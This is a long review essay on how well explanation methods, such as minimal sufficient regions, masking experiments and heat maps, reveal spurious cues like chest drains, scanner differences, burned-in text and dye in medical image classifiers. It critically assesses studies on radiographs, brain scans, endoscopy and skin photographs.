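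Navaratnarajah and colleagues illustrate the method with one patient, whose scan the classifier labelled "stroke" with 98% confidence. The region ReX found was near a lesion in the right half of the brain but ran at right angles to it. The researchers give no average overlap or region size for the other patients, so the study shows that ReX can run on a three-dimensional scan but not how often its regions fall on strokes.

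The researchers see the regions away from the lesion as a possible source of new biological insight. This is plausible, because a stroke can affect distant parts of the brain. But the simpler explanation is that the classifier learned to tell the two collections of scans apart. Testing it on scans of healthy people from the hospitals that supplied the stroke scans would help decide between these explanations. If it labelled those people "stroke" too, that would suggest the regions reflect a fault in the data.

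Such faults are easy to introduce. In Arudkar and colleagues' study, all the patients with Parkinson's disease came from one research project, while most of the healthy people came from two others.

Anyone who chose the fill whose regions best matched the lesions would have picked zeros here. If the classifier was recognising the collections, that choice would have discarded the only fill that hinted at this.

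### Explaining "no tumor"

Blake and colleagues explained only positive labels, so their comparison doesn't cover the 118 slices in which the classifier missed a tumour, where a doctor would most need a warning. *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* (Kelly, Chockler and Blake, 2025) presents nito, a tool for explaining negative labels. nito uses the classifier and a dataset to compute a template in advance, then projects it onto each new scan that gets the label "no tumor". It therefore does not have to rank the pixels of each scan, the step for which Chockler and Halpern had seen no obvious method. It does not need access to the network's internals, so it can be used with proprietary products. Kelly, Chockler and Blake tried it on several medical datasets of solid tumours.

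A fixed template can work only if the same anatomy appears in roughly the same place in every image, which is realistic for aligned brain scans but less so for photographs of skin. The dataset also has to represent future patients' tumours. If it contains no very small tumours, for instance, the template may leave gaps that a small tumour could fit inside.

The template comes from the classifier and the dataset, so a healthy scan and a scan with a missed tumour would get the same template. It could remind a doctor which places to inspect, but it adds no evidence that the label is right for a particular patient.

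#### Changing a healthy image until the label changes

The method of Kelly and colleagues works on individual images. It shifts a rectangle of a negative image towards the brightness values of a diseased region. They used 560 brain scan slices from the same tumour collection and 277 skin photographs from a public archive. These were all the test images that the classifiers had labelled negative, including those in which they had missed the disease, because a doctor using the method would not yet know which labels were right.

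A result counted as a success only if the label changed and the new image stayed close to the original. The researchers measured closeness in several ways. LPIPS uses a trained network to estimate how different two images look to a person, and SSIM compares their local brightness, contrast and structure. Both limits below are distances, so 0 means no difference:

| Images | LPIPS limit | SSIM limit | Success with complete regions |
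|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.25 | 0.20 | 85% |
| Skin photographs | 0.48 | 0.21 | 67% |

The skin result is weaker than it looks from the two percentages, because the method succeeded less often there even with an LPIPS limit almost twice as high. When the researchers allowed still larger changes to the skin photographs, the competing methods succeeded more often. These methods included two image generators and one that pastes the whole region from the diseased image into the negative one. In the examples shown, pasting replaced the entire skin lesion, so an auditor would learn little about the original photograph.

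One of the generators, a GAN (a network trained to produce images that pass as real), changed the label for most of the brain scans. But its outputs resembled each other far more than the original scans did. Kelly and colleagues conclude that it had learned its own shortcut, which was to turn every scan into nearly the same image. This supports their decision not to use a generator.

They explicitly put auditing ahead of clinical realism. Arudkar and colleagues made the opposite choice and trained a generator that can only bend and stretch the anatomy. Its changes flipped their Parkinson's classifier's label for more than 98% of images. A neurologist can read the result as a change in the shape of the brain. But the restriction means that every explanation describes shape, even if the classifier mainly uses the image brightness typical of a particular scanner.

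Kelly and colleagues' approach can expose that kind of fault, but their success rates do not measure how well it does so. The 85% for brain scans may partly reflect a classifier whose label is easy to change. Blake and colleagues expected a classifier for these scans to rely mainly on the brightness of the tumour, so moving a rectangle towards tumour-like values could be enough to change the label. A useful control would shift the same rectangle by the same amount towards values from healthy tissue. If that changed the label nearly as often, the minimal regions would have contributed very little.

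### Endoscopy: very small regions and a patch of dye

The smallest regions reported for a diagnostic label come from pictures of the digestive tract. Tuba, Veinovic and colleagues (2026), in *Swarm Intelligence-Guided Hybrid Transfer Learning for Gastrointestinal Polyp Classification*, trained classifiers on Kvasir, a public collection with eight labels and 1,000 pictures for each. To find a sufficient region, they used a swarm of candidate boxes that change position and size, drawn towards the best box found so far. The score of a box is

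confidence in the label × (1 − share of the picture inside the box)

They report one picture per label:

| Label | Region, share of picture | Confidence, whole picture | Confidence, region alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyed lifted polyp | 0.5% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Oesophagitis | 0.6% | 85.3% | 99.8% |
| Dyed resection margin | 1.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Normal Z-line | 1.1% | 85.9% | 99.0% |
| Polyp | 2.0% | 93.5% | 99.9% |
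| Normal pylorus | 2.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Normal caecum | 2.6% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 10.2% | 72.5% | 98.6% |

Tuba and colleagues conclude that the classifier recognises some conditions from a tiny landmark, while ulcerative colitis requires a larger area because the inflammation is spread out. This makes medical sense, but one picture per label is not enough to establish it. The formula can also favour a larger box than the classifier needs. The colitis box scores 0.986 × 0.898 = 0.885. A box covering 0.5% of the picture would need a confidence of 89% to match that, so the search would reject it at 80%, even though the classifier's confidence on the whole picture was only 72.5%. The classifier may therefore need much less than 10.2% of the picture to keep its original confidence.

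The test also differs from hiding pixels because Tuba and colleagues crop the picture to the box. Cropping avoids having to choose what replaces the hidden pixels, but it probably changes the scale. The smallest crop, 16 by 16 pixels, would have to be enlarged 14 times in each direction to fill the classifier's usual input of 224 by 224. The classifier's training pictures contained nothing like that, so its high confidence could be as accidental as its response to a black square.

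The positions of the boxes raise further doubts. According to their coordinates, six of the eight boxes extend past the edge of the image, and the reported sizes match only the parts inside it. For oesophagitis, an inflammation of the gullet, the part inside is a 16-by-19-pixel patch near a corner. The researchers interpret this patch as part of the ring around the opening of the gullet, but elsewhere they describe that opening as a central landmark.

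#### A check against outlined polyps

Tuba and colleagues ran a larger test on 100 images in which experts had outlined the polyps. They rewrote the search code because they had not kept the original in a reusable form. The boxes covered an average of 6.3% of the image, compared with 2.0% in the single example. The average overlap between the boxes and the polyps, measured as shared area divided by combined area, was only 0.053.

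They say that a search for small regions is bound to produce low overlap, which is partly right. If a box lies wholly inside a polyp, the overlap is the box's area divided by the polyp's. A polyp cannot be larger than the picture, so if every box had been inside its polyp, the average overlap would have been at least 0.063. The reported average is lower, so some boxes must have lain partly or wholly outside. If polyps filled about a fifth of each picture, boxes of this size placed at random would have an average overlap of roughly 0.05 to 0.06.

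This could still be an accurate result about a poor classifier. The check used ResNet50, which recognised only 545 of 1,000 outlined polyps. DenseNet121, another network in the study, recognised 973, and its Grad-CAM maps overlapped the polyps more (0.38, compared with 0.09 for ResNet50). Running the box search on DenseNet121 would show whether its regions also overlap the polyps more. No gastroenterologist reviewed the regions for either network.

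#### What the dye shows

Two of the labels involve dye. Doctors can inject dyed fluid under a polyp to lift it before cutting it out, and the edges of the wound stay dyed afterwards. A stained patch covering 0.5% of a picture was enough for the classifier to assign the label "dyed lifted polyp". Tuba and colleagues conclude that the classifier responds to the stain rather than the shape of the tissue, and that it would fail on polyps without dye.

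The patch supports part of this, since the classifier does not need the whole polyp in view to label that one picture. But the polyp's shape might also have been sufficient, and a search that returns one box cannot rule that out. One picture also doesn't show what the classifier does with the other 999.

The dye is also part of what the label describes, unlike a chest drain on a radiograph. The same classifier can give the label "polyp", which is correct for a polyp without dye. The dye becomes a spurious cue when the classifier uses it in place of the rest of the label, for example by reporting a lifted polyp wherever it finds stained tissue.

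Tuba and colleagues' combined classifier correctly labelled 96% of 1,991 pictures of lifted polyps and wound edges in another collection. Colour alone should not separate the two, since both are stained. Tuba and colleagues attribute the difference to the pattern of the stain, but a patch of 16 by 16 pixels has little room for a pattern. The shade of the dye may have been enough, or the enlarged crop may have produced the label by accident. Researchers could test these explanations by recolouring the dye to match the surrounding tissue, or by running the classifier on stained tissue that contains no polyp.

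## Experiments that hide the anatomy, and the cues they uncover

A more general way to test whether a classifier needs the anatomy is to hide it in every image and measure how well the classifier still works. According to *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, if a collection of chest radiographs is unbiased, the AUC should fall towards 0.5 as researchers hide more of the lungs. It should barely change if they start with the lungs alone and add the background, because the disease was already visible.

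### Chest radiographs without lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, ran this kind of test on 93,203 radiographs from PadChest, a public collection from a Spanish hospital. They used lung outlines drawn by another network to make five versions of the collection:

- the full radiographs
- everything except the lungs, cut out along their outline
- everything except a rectangle around both lungs
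- only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- only the rectangle around both lungs

The rectangle removes the shape of the lungs and includes the heart, which lies between them. The researchers trained separate networks on each version and tested them on all five. The networks had to recognise pneumothorax, pneumonia, effusion, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue).

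When the training and test images had the same masking, every version worked well. The AUC for effusion ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. The lowest AUC for any label was 0.74, for pneumonia, from networks trained and tested with the inside of the rectangle hidden. Using only the margins of the chest radiographs, these networks ranked a patient with pneumonia above a patient without it about three times in four.

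Part of this performance could come from who the patients were. Sourget and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on only each patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. Its AUC was 0.77 for cardiomegaly, 0.72 for effusion, 0.71 for atelectasis, 0.70 for pneumothorax and 0.60 for pneumonia. A network that could estimate age and sex from the shoulders would therefore do better than guessing. But the networks given images without lungs beat this baseline for all five labels, so they must have used other information too.

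These results show that the information exists outside the lungs, but a classifier trained on ordinary radiographs might still ignore it. To test this, the researchers gave masked images to the networks they had trained on full images. For every label, these networks did better on radiographs without lungs than on those with only the lungs. With only the lungs visible, the AUC for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia was near or below 0.5.

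The comparison is less damning if some of the poor performance on lungs-only images comes from their being unfamiliar, which it may, because they look less like the training images. Sourget and colleagues compared the network's internal signals for full and masked radiographs, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. The similarity was 0.90 for images without lungs and 0.76 for images with only the lungs. Unfamiliarity does not explain the good performance without lungs well, though, since it would not lead a network to rank sick patients above healthy ones.

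#### What a radiology resident could find

A radiology resident with five years of experience also read 75 test images, three for each combination of label and masking. The 30 images without lungs contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and the resident found two. Both were in images with the lungs cut out along their outline, and one was an enlarged heart, which that masking leaves visible.

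This makes it unlikely that the networks were using obvious signs of disease in the margins. However, the comparison involved only one reader, a resident who had practised on ten images, while the networks had trained on thousands of lungless images. The resident also found the full radiographs difficult, partly because they weren't labelled with the direction of the beam, which affects how large the heart looks.

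### Innocent explanations

Cutting the lungs out along their outline does not hide every sign of disease. Fluid around the lung can lie partly outside the outline, and an enlarged heart is outside it by definition. For these two labels, a good AUC after this cut is not evidence of a spurious cue, and only masking the rectangle is a fair test.

Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this explanation. They trained networks on 10,486 radiographs from a US collection, using the full images, a tight mask around the lungs or a looser one. For one network design, the average AUC over five abnormalities was 0.794 with full images, 0.786 with the tight mask and 0.792 with the loose one. They attribute the small loss to missing anatomy near the lungs, such as the area where the large vessels enter. But a looser mask also lets in more drains and markers, so its higher AUC does not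 prove that anatomy was responsible. Images of the same patient could also appear in both the training and test sets.

Their result is compatible with that of Sourget and colleagues, whose networks also worked well when trained and tested on lungs alone. A network could learn to use either the lungs or the rest of the image, because each can be enough for a label, as the pleural line and the drain each were in the invented radiograph.

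Another explanation is that when researchers cut out the lungs along their outline, the empty shape still shows how large the lungs are and how far the heart pushes into them. To hide this shape, Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues removed the lungs as rectangles in *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening* (2021). They trained networks to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal radiographs. One network was 91% accurate on full radiographs, 90% with the lungs cut out along their outline and 85% with them removed as rectangles. Guessing would give about 33%.

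The outline may explain some of the gap between 90% and 85%, although the boxes also hide more of the image. It cannot explain the 85% itself. This network caught slightly more of the COVID-19 cases with the lungs boxed out (88%) than on full radiographs (87%). The size and position of a box still reveal a little about the chest, but the network more likely succeeded because the COVID-19 images came from different sources than the others.

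If the cues are specific to one collection, they should stop working in another. Sourget and colleagues tested their PadChest networks on 22,004 radiographs from the United States. Networks trained without lungs had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.63, and those trained on full radiographs had 0.56 to 0.72. The 0.63 was for effusion, which fits the idea that some real fluid lies outside the lung outline. But all the US test images were full radiographs, which put the networks trained on masked images at a disadvantage.

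Pneumothorax is the most important exception here. Networks trained only on the lungs reached 0.60 on the US radiographs, compared with 0.56 for those trained on full images, though both figures are too low for clinical use. The lungs-only networks did better despite the unfamiliar format, as expected if the full-image networks had relied on areas outside the lungs that differ between hospitals.

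### When the right region hides the wrong reason

The same experiment gave a different result for glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for it in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and compare the disc with the hollow at its centre, called the cup. Sourget and colleagues used 1,345 photographs of the retina:

| Part of the photograph in view | AUC |
|---|---|
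| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Full photograph | 0.68 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

Here the networks did need the anatomy, which might have satisfied an auditor. The researchers then enlarged the masks for only the healthy or only the glaucoma images. The networks trained on the disc alone reached an AUC of 1.0 at the smallest enlargement. They had evidently learned to use the size of the visible patch, though disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

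Cutting out the disc along its edge makes its size unusually easy to measure, which may be why these networks beat the ones given the full photograph. The test does not prove that the networks given the full photograph also relied on size, but it does show a limit of explanations that only give a location. A minimal region on the optic disc would satisfy most doctors, whether the classifier compared the cup with the disc or only measured the disc.

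### Confident labels from fragments

In the experiments on lungs and discs, researchers used medical knowledge to choose what to hide. Carter and colleagues instead used the search for sufficient regions, in their work on what they call overinterpretation. A classifier overinterprets an image when it finds strong evidence for a label in parts that contain nothing a person would recognise as relevant. Their networks did this with small photographs, staying confident when only 5% of each image was left. Four people who tried to label these fragments were right 19.2% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten labels.

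Carter and colleagues argue that the classifiers' confidence reflects real patterns in the dataset rather than a malfunction on strange inputs. They trained new networks on only these fragments and tested them on fragments of new photographs. One design reached 95.0% accuracy, compared with 95.2% on full photographs. Randomly chosen fragments of the same size gave only 51%.

The high accuracy may overstate how much the pixels themselves reveal, a problem similar to the one with the lung outline. The first network chose each fragment after processing the whole photograph, so the positions of the chosen pixels may reveal the label it assigned, and a new network could learn to use those positions. The random fragments avoid this problem, and the 51% accuracy on them is still five times as good as guessing.

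The evidence is easier to interpret on larger photographs. The regions sufficient for 90% confidence covered about 9% of the image on average and clustered along its borders, while the objects were usually near the centre. The region included bamboo in a photograph of a giant panda, and was sky in one of a traffic light. Bamboo often appears with pandas in photographs, so ordinary test accuracy cannot reveal the fault.

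Carter and colleagues found that the minimal regions for wrongly labelled photographs were consistently smaller than those for correctly labelled ones, even though the networks were less confident in the wrong labels. If medical classifiers behave the same way, which would need testing on scans, a very small region is a reason for caution. Carter and colleagues also warn against methods that push explanations towards what people expect.

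### Hospitals, drains and COVID-19

Radiographs can also contain cues that predict a label without showing the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 radiographs from three US hospital systems. At one system, 34.2% of the radiographs had the label "pneumonia", and at another only 1.2% did. Ranking every radiograph from the first above every radiograph from the second gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could exploit this difference, because networks identified the source of more than 99.9% of the radiographs from these two systems. A pneumonia classifier trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new radiographs from those two systems and 0.815 on radiographs from the third.

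A radiologist, not an explanation tool, found the chest drain problem that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported in 2019. While reviewing the classifier's mistakes, the radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. When the classifier flagged a case, it was right 90% of the time if the patient had a drain and 60% of the time if not. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* repeated the comparison with a classifier trained and tested on another US collection and found an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without.

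During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers trained many classifiers on hastily combined image collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such systems appeared accurate but failed at new hospitals. They also warned that testing on outside data is not enough to show that a system relies on signs of the disease.

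In *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) trained four networks to distinguish COVID-19 cases from other patients, taking each group from a different image collection. On new images with the same pairing of source and diagnosis, the networks caught 84% to 94% of the COVID-19 cases. When the researchers swapped the sources, the networks caught only 4% to 8%, because they had learned to recognise the collections.

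Heat maps suggested that the networks were relying on text or symbols, since the highlighted areas were often outside the lungs and often included places where radiographs carry such markings. Dhont and colleagues therefore set everything outside the lungs to zero in one of the mixed collections and trained the networks again. Performance hardly changed, though it should have dropped sharply if text had been the only cue. The networks still did well on the collection they had trained on and poorly on another.

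Dhont and colleagues conclude that the cue was a difference in overall pixel values, such as contrast or noise, that remained after they tried to standardise the images. The original networks may still have used the text, since the retrained ones could have learned another cue once the text was gone. Either way, an auditor who believed the heat maps and erased the text would not have fixed the problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* also found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, the public collection used for many of these classifiers, but none in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

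### Attention to burned-in text

Many radiographs contain text in the image itself, such as a hospital's name or a letter marking the patient's right side. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a network trained to recognise frontal views became significantly less accurate when the researchers removed the text from its test images. Networks trained without text did well whichever way the researchers removed it. This is good evidence that the first network used the text.

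Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for such a cue inside the network instead. In a vision transformer, attention heads assign each image patch a weight that determines how much of its information they pass on. The researchers examined all 144 heads of one transformer. In 123 of 200 radiographs from a COVID-19 collection, a single head gave the top left corner, where the text often is, more than twice the average weight of the centre. On one radiograph with letters in that corner, the head put 35% of its total weight on one of the 196 patches.

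They then painted over the corner with texture from the surrounding image. In the 123 affected radiographs, the head's attention to the lungs rose by an average factor of 1.52, while in the others it stayed the same. This is convincing evidence that the text draws the head's attention.

The head's response to text does not show that the text affects a diagnosis. The transformer in this part of the study was trained on ordinary photographs, not radiographs, so the head cannot have learned that hospital text correlates with disease. It probably responds to small, high-contrast details. Even if a head passes on information about text, later layers may give that information no weight in the score for a label.

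Muhumuza and Kalenzi tested this by switching off the head in a transformer that other developers had trained to label chest radiographs. The label changed for 4.9% of the affected radiographs and 5.2% of the others (p = 0.340). When they also switched off two more suspicious heads, the label changed for 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. If the classifier had depended on these heads to read the text, the labels of the affected radiographs should have changed more often than those of the others.

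Muhumuza and Kalenzi interpret the result as evidence that the network stores the text cue in many components, so that removing three makes no difference. They also say it rules out a weak signal, but it does not, because the same numbers would result if the classifier ignored the text altogether. A better test would be to paint over the text and count how many labels change, as the study of frontal views did. They painted over the text but report only how the attention moved. Their claim that testing a classifier's outputs cannot find such a cue therefore goes further than their evidence.

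### What a small region can and cannot show

A minimal region has an advantage over attention, because the search does test the classifier's output. But it can only reveal a cue that has a place in the image:

| Cue | Where it is | What a small sufficient region could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Chest drain or pacemaker | one part of the image | the device |
| Side marker or hospital text | usually a corner | the letters |
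| Scanner, exposure, sharpness | the whole image | almost any patch, including lung |
| Age and sex | bones, heart and soft tissue | ordinary anatomy |

Suppose a classifier divides a radiograph into 20 patches and labels it "pneumothorax" if it scores at least 5 points. The classifier ignores the lungs and adds a point for every visible patch that contains the noise pattern of one scanner. In a radiograph from that scanner, any five patches form a minimal sufficient region, so there are 15,504 such regions. A search might return five patches along the edge of the lung, and a doctor would have no reason to object. Removing the label would require hiding 16 patches.

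A very large necessary region, or sufficient regions that appear in different places across searches, can therefore be a sign of a cue spread over the image. But a disease that affects both lungs could produce the same pattern, and search results vary from run to run anyway.

A region on the lung is therefore only weak evidence that the classifier's reasoning is sound. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) trained 30 classifiers to tell melanomas from moles and found heat maps that highlighted the dark corners of some photographs. They suggest that doctors could treat such a map as a reason to ignore the prediction, but they do not count a map that highlights the lesion as proof of sound reasoning.

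Some cues fit neither category. Zech and colleagues mapped which parts of a radiograph identified the hospital, and so many did that the side markers stood out only after they subtracted the average. A region on the marker would have been correct, but removing the marker would have left plenty of other evidence. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports the opposite case. A pneumothorax classifier performed differently for men and women, but the difference was no longer significant when the test set had equal shares of men and women with drains. Much of the difference therefore came from an object that a small region could show, although it looked like the effect of a cue spread through the anatomy.

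Hiding parts of an image is a less effective way to detect a classifier's dependence on the scanner. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* found that a COVID-19 classifier could work at a new hospital if the hospital's X-ray device converted radiation into brightness in a similar way to the original device, but not if it was a different type of device. That difference isn't confined to any one patch of the image.

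PadChest itself may contain such a cue. Its radiographs come from two makes of scanner, and the counts Pedersen and colleagues give imply that the label "pneumothorax" is about nine times as common in images from one as in images from the other. Ranking the radiographs by scanner alone would give an AUC of about 0.70, which could explain part of the performance of the networks given images without lungs. One scanner's images also carry an "R" in the corner. A region on that letter might mean that the classifier uses the marker, but a classifier could also recognise the scanner from its noise, without the letter.

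Comparing a classifier's overall AUC with its AUC on each scanner can reveal more here than a minimal region can. Pedersen and colleagues' pneumothorax classifier had an AUC of 0.875 on all the PadChest test images, but only 0.801 on images from one scanner and 0.852 on images from the other. The overall AUC is higher than both, which suggests that the classifier benefits from telling the scanners apart or from differences between their patients. One scanner contributed only four cases of pneumothorax, so the figures are uncertain, but any hospital that records which scanner it used can make the same check.

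## Tests of whether explanations expose a faulty classifier

Comparing a classifier's AUC on images from each scanner can expose a fault only if someone already suspects the scanner, whereas explanations are supposed to help even when nobody suspects a problem. Researchers have tested this by planting a cue in training images and checking whether explanations reveal it. They have also run ordinary classifiers at new hospitals to see whether explanations reveal their mistakes. Nearly all of these tests used heat maps.

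### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who has to check a finished network that grades arthritis in knee radiographs. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the image.

Researchers trained small convolutional networks and ResNet-50s on three tasks: estimating age group from hand radiographs, grading arthritis in knee radiographs and naming dog breeds. To make some of the networks faulty, they added a cue to the training images of one class. The cue was a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They put the tag on the hand radiographs of children who had not reached puberty.

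A network may not use a planted cue, so the researchers measured how much each network depended on it. They added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the label switched to the cue's class. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. This is close to a test of whether the cue is a sufficient region, with another patient's radiograph filling the rest of the image.

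They then compared heat maps from four gradient-based methods, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical, above 0.75 is high and 0.2 to 0.4 is weak. These are the results for the hand radiographs. The first figure in each cell is the range for three of the methods, and the second is for guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces the score back to the pixels:

| Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
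|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, cue in the image, against a map that marks only the cue | 0.65–0.67; 0.81 | 0.19–0.21; 0.13 |
| Sound network, cue in the image, against a map that marks only the cue | 0.46–0.56; 0.61 | not given |
| Faulty against sound network, cue in the image | 0.51–0.55; 0.68 | 0.47–0.49; 0.51 |
| Faulty against sound network, no cue in the image | 0.35–0.39; 0.75 | 0.24–0.29; 0.64 |

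An engineer who already suspects the tag can get some help from these maps. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing an image that contains the tag and asking for an explanation of the class associated with it. But the blur hardly showed up in the maps, even though the researchers knew where it was.

The maps also produced false alarms, because maps of sound networks often marked the tag too. With plain gradients, the maps matched the tag with a score of 0.65 for faulty networks and 0.56 for sound ones. On the dog photographs, the scores were 0.71 for faulty networks and 0.76 for sound ones, so a highlighted tag was no evidence of a fault. The maps may have marked the tag because its letters have sharp edges. *RoentMod* (2025), a paper on a tool for altering chest radiographs, cites studies in which some heat maps stayed nearly the same after researchers randomised the network's weights. This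 suggests that such maps partly trace edges in the image.

The last row represents an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag and looks at images without it. With guided backpropagation, the faulty network's maps closely resembled the sound network's, so the engineer would not be alerted to the fault. The other methods' maps differed between the two networks, but Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these would not alert the engineer either, which is reasonable because the engineer has no sound network to compare with. The low similarity is also hard to interpret, because the tables don't include a figure for two sound networks trained from different starting weights.

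Two other kinds of explanation had the same weakness. TCAV measures how sensitive a label is to a concept the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it was less reliable at detecting the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, faulty and sound networks had similar scores. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It can expose the tag if the user starts from a tagged image and notices that the top-ranked images are tagged too.

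#### Whether people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues. The median answers were:

| Explanation shown | Sound, not told | Faulty, not told | Sound, told | Faulty, told |
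|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who had TCAV and knew about the cues rejected the faulty classifier. Participants with heat maps gave the sound classifier a median rating of 4 and the faulty one a 3, which is the middle of the scale and so not a rejection. Their ratings were the same whether or not they knew about the cues. Participants who had TCAV but didn't know about the cues also gave these ratings. The participants judged dog photographs, so the results may not apply to radiologists.

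Earlier tests had more success, including those in Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues' *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, where some heat maps revealed a planted cue. But the researchers in that study knew which cue to look for.

### Other planted cues, and how many images to check

Results on chest radiographs are more encouraging. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, planted three kinds of spurious cue in the images and compared five methods that explain an already trained classifier with Attri-Net, a classifier built to explain itself. SHAP and Attri-Net did best and reliably identified the faulty classifiers. Test accuracy could not have identified them, because test images from the same source contain the same cue.

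*Attri-Net* (2024) describes a test in which the explanation exposed the fault. The researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to radiographs of patients with an enlarged heart. Attri-Net produces one picture per diagnosis that summarises what it has learned, and the text was clearly readable in the picture for an enlarged heart. It was also faintly visible in the picture for fluid in the lungs, which they had not targeted, probably because the two conditions often occur together. An auditor could spot the text at a glance, but a hospital can't get such a picture from a product built in another way.

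For most classifiers, someone has to look through explanations of many images. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, tried to reduce this work by counting. They took a collection of horse and zebra photographs, added a watermark to 10% of the horse photographs (5% of the collection), and trained a classifier on the result. They edited one segment of each photograph at a time, such as the watermark, a tree or the grass, and recorded which edits changed the label. If editing a segment changes the label, that segment is a necessary region, though not always a minimal one.

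The watermark changed the label in only 1.2% of the photographs, so an auditor would have to check about 250 for a 95% chance of finding even one with the watermark as a necessary region. Six other kinds of segment changed the label more often, including trees (5.3%) and grass (4.6%). Chest drains should be much easier to find, since Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' review found them in 80% of pneumothorax cases. If a tool showed the drain in half of the cases that had one, checking six pneumothorax radiographs would give the same 95% chance.

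When Hinns and Martens counted, for each kind of segment, only the photographs in which it appeared, the watermark moved to first place, with edits to it changing the label 24.5% of the time. Banners followed at 23.8% and rocks at 21.7%, so an auditor who did not already suspect the watermark would have little reason to single it out. In most of the watermarked photographs where the label did not change, the horse was probably enough to keep it, as the pleural line is in the invented radiograph when the drain is hidden.

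Hinns and Martens painted over the watermarks with generated background but blurred most other segments, so the rates are not strictly comparable. The test also depended on knowing the cue. The program found the watermarks because they had told it to look for them. A program dividing the image without such a hint may never isolate the cue. When Adebayo and colleagues tried automatic segmentation, it separated the hospital tag from its surroundings in only 25% of images.

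Pooling explanations can still reveal a dependence before it has much effect on accuracy. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025), researchers trained classifiers after adding watermarks to different shares of the training images. When 25% of these images had watermarks, the watermark had an average rank of about 2.3 among 12 kinds of segment, while accuracy changed by only 3.6%. But they measured this on test images that all had a watermark, and the watermark was one of the 12 kinds they had chosen.

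#### Sorting heat maps without naming the cue

Another approach, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), uses a program to group similar heat maps and has a person inspect each group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) illustrates it with handwritten digits, where half the zeros were red and all other digits were white. The maps for the zeros formed two clear groups, one for zeros that the network recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape.

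Their study mainly compares ways to repair faulty classifiers, many of which require knowing which training images contain the cue. SpRAy identified these images poorly when the cue was complex or when very few images departed from the usual pairing of cue and label. Medical image collections often have both problems. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) adds that grouping explanation maps can hide a cue that changes position or appears in only some images, such as a chest drain, which does both.

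The repair method that worked most consistently in Delzer and Bender's comparison doesn't require anyone to name the cue. It alters each image until the classifier's label changes, and an expert then judges whether the new label is right. If the label changed because of a bolder watermark, the expert says no, and the altered image goes back into the training data with its original label. A doctor could therefore do the audit by answering many small questions. But the method needs a generator that makes realistic changes, which is hard to guarantee for radiographs.

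### Cues that nobody planted

*Auditing Sybil* (2026) is the best counterexample to the pessimistic findings. It estimated how much particular image regions contributed to the predictions of Sybil, a network that predicts lung cancer risk from CT scans. In one benign case, half of the predicted risk came from two symmetrical objects outside the body, which were ECG electrodes attached to the skin. In another scan, the region that contributed most was an object that looked like the metal snaps on a hospital gown.

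Nobody had planted these cues, so the examples show that an explanation can reveal a fault nobody suspected. But the cues were unusually easy to recognise because they were outside the body, where no lung tumour can be. A drain inside the chest, close to the disease, would be harder to notice. The examples also can't show how many other cues the researchers missed, whereas planting cues lets researchers count how many of them go unnoticed.

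Some cues are invisible even to experts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites evidence that networks can predict patients' race from medical images in which people cannot see any sign of it. An earlier study by the same researchers compared heat maps for Alzheimer's disease with those for sex and race on brain scans, and found that the disease classifiers were using demographic cues. This comparison can reveal a classifier's use of cues that people cannot see, but only if someone thinks to test for sex or race.

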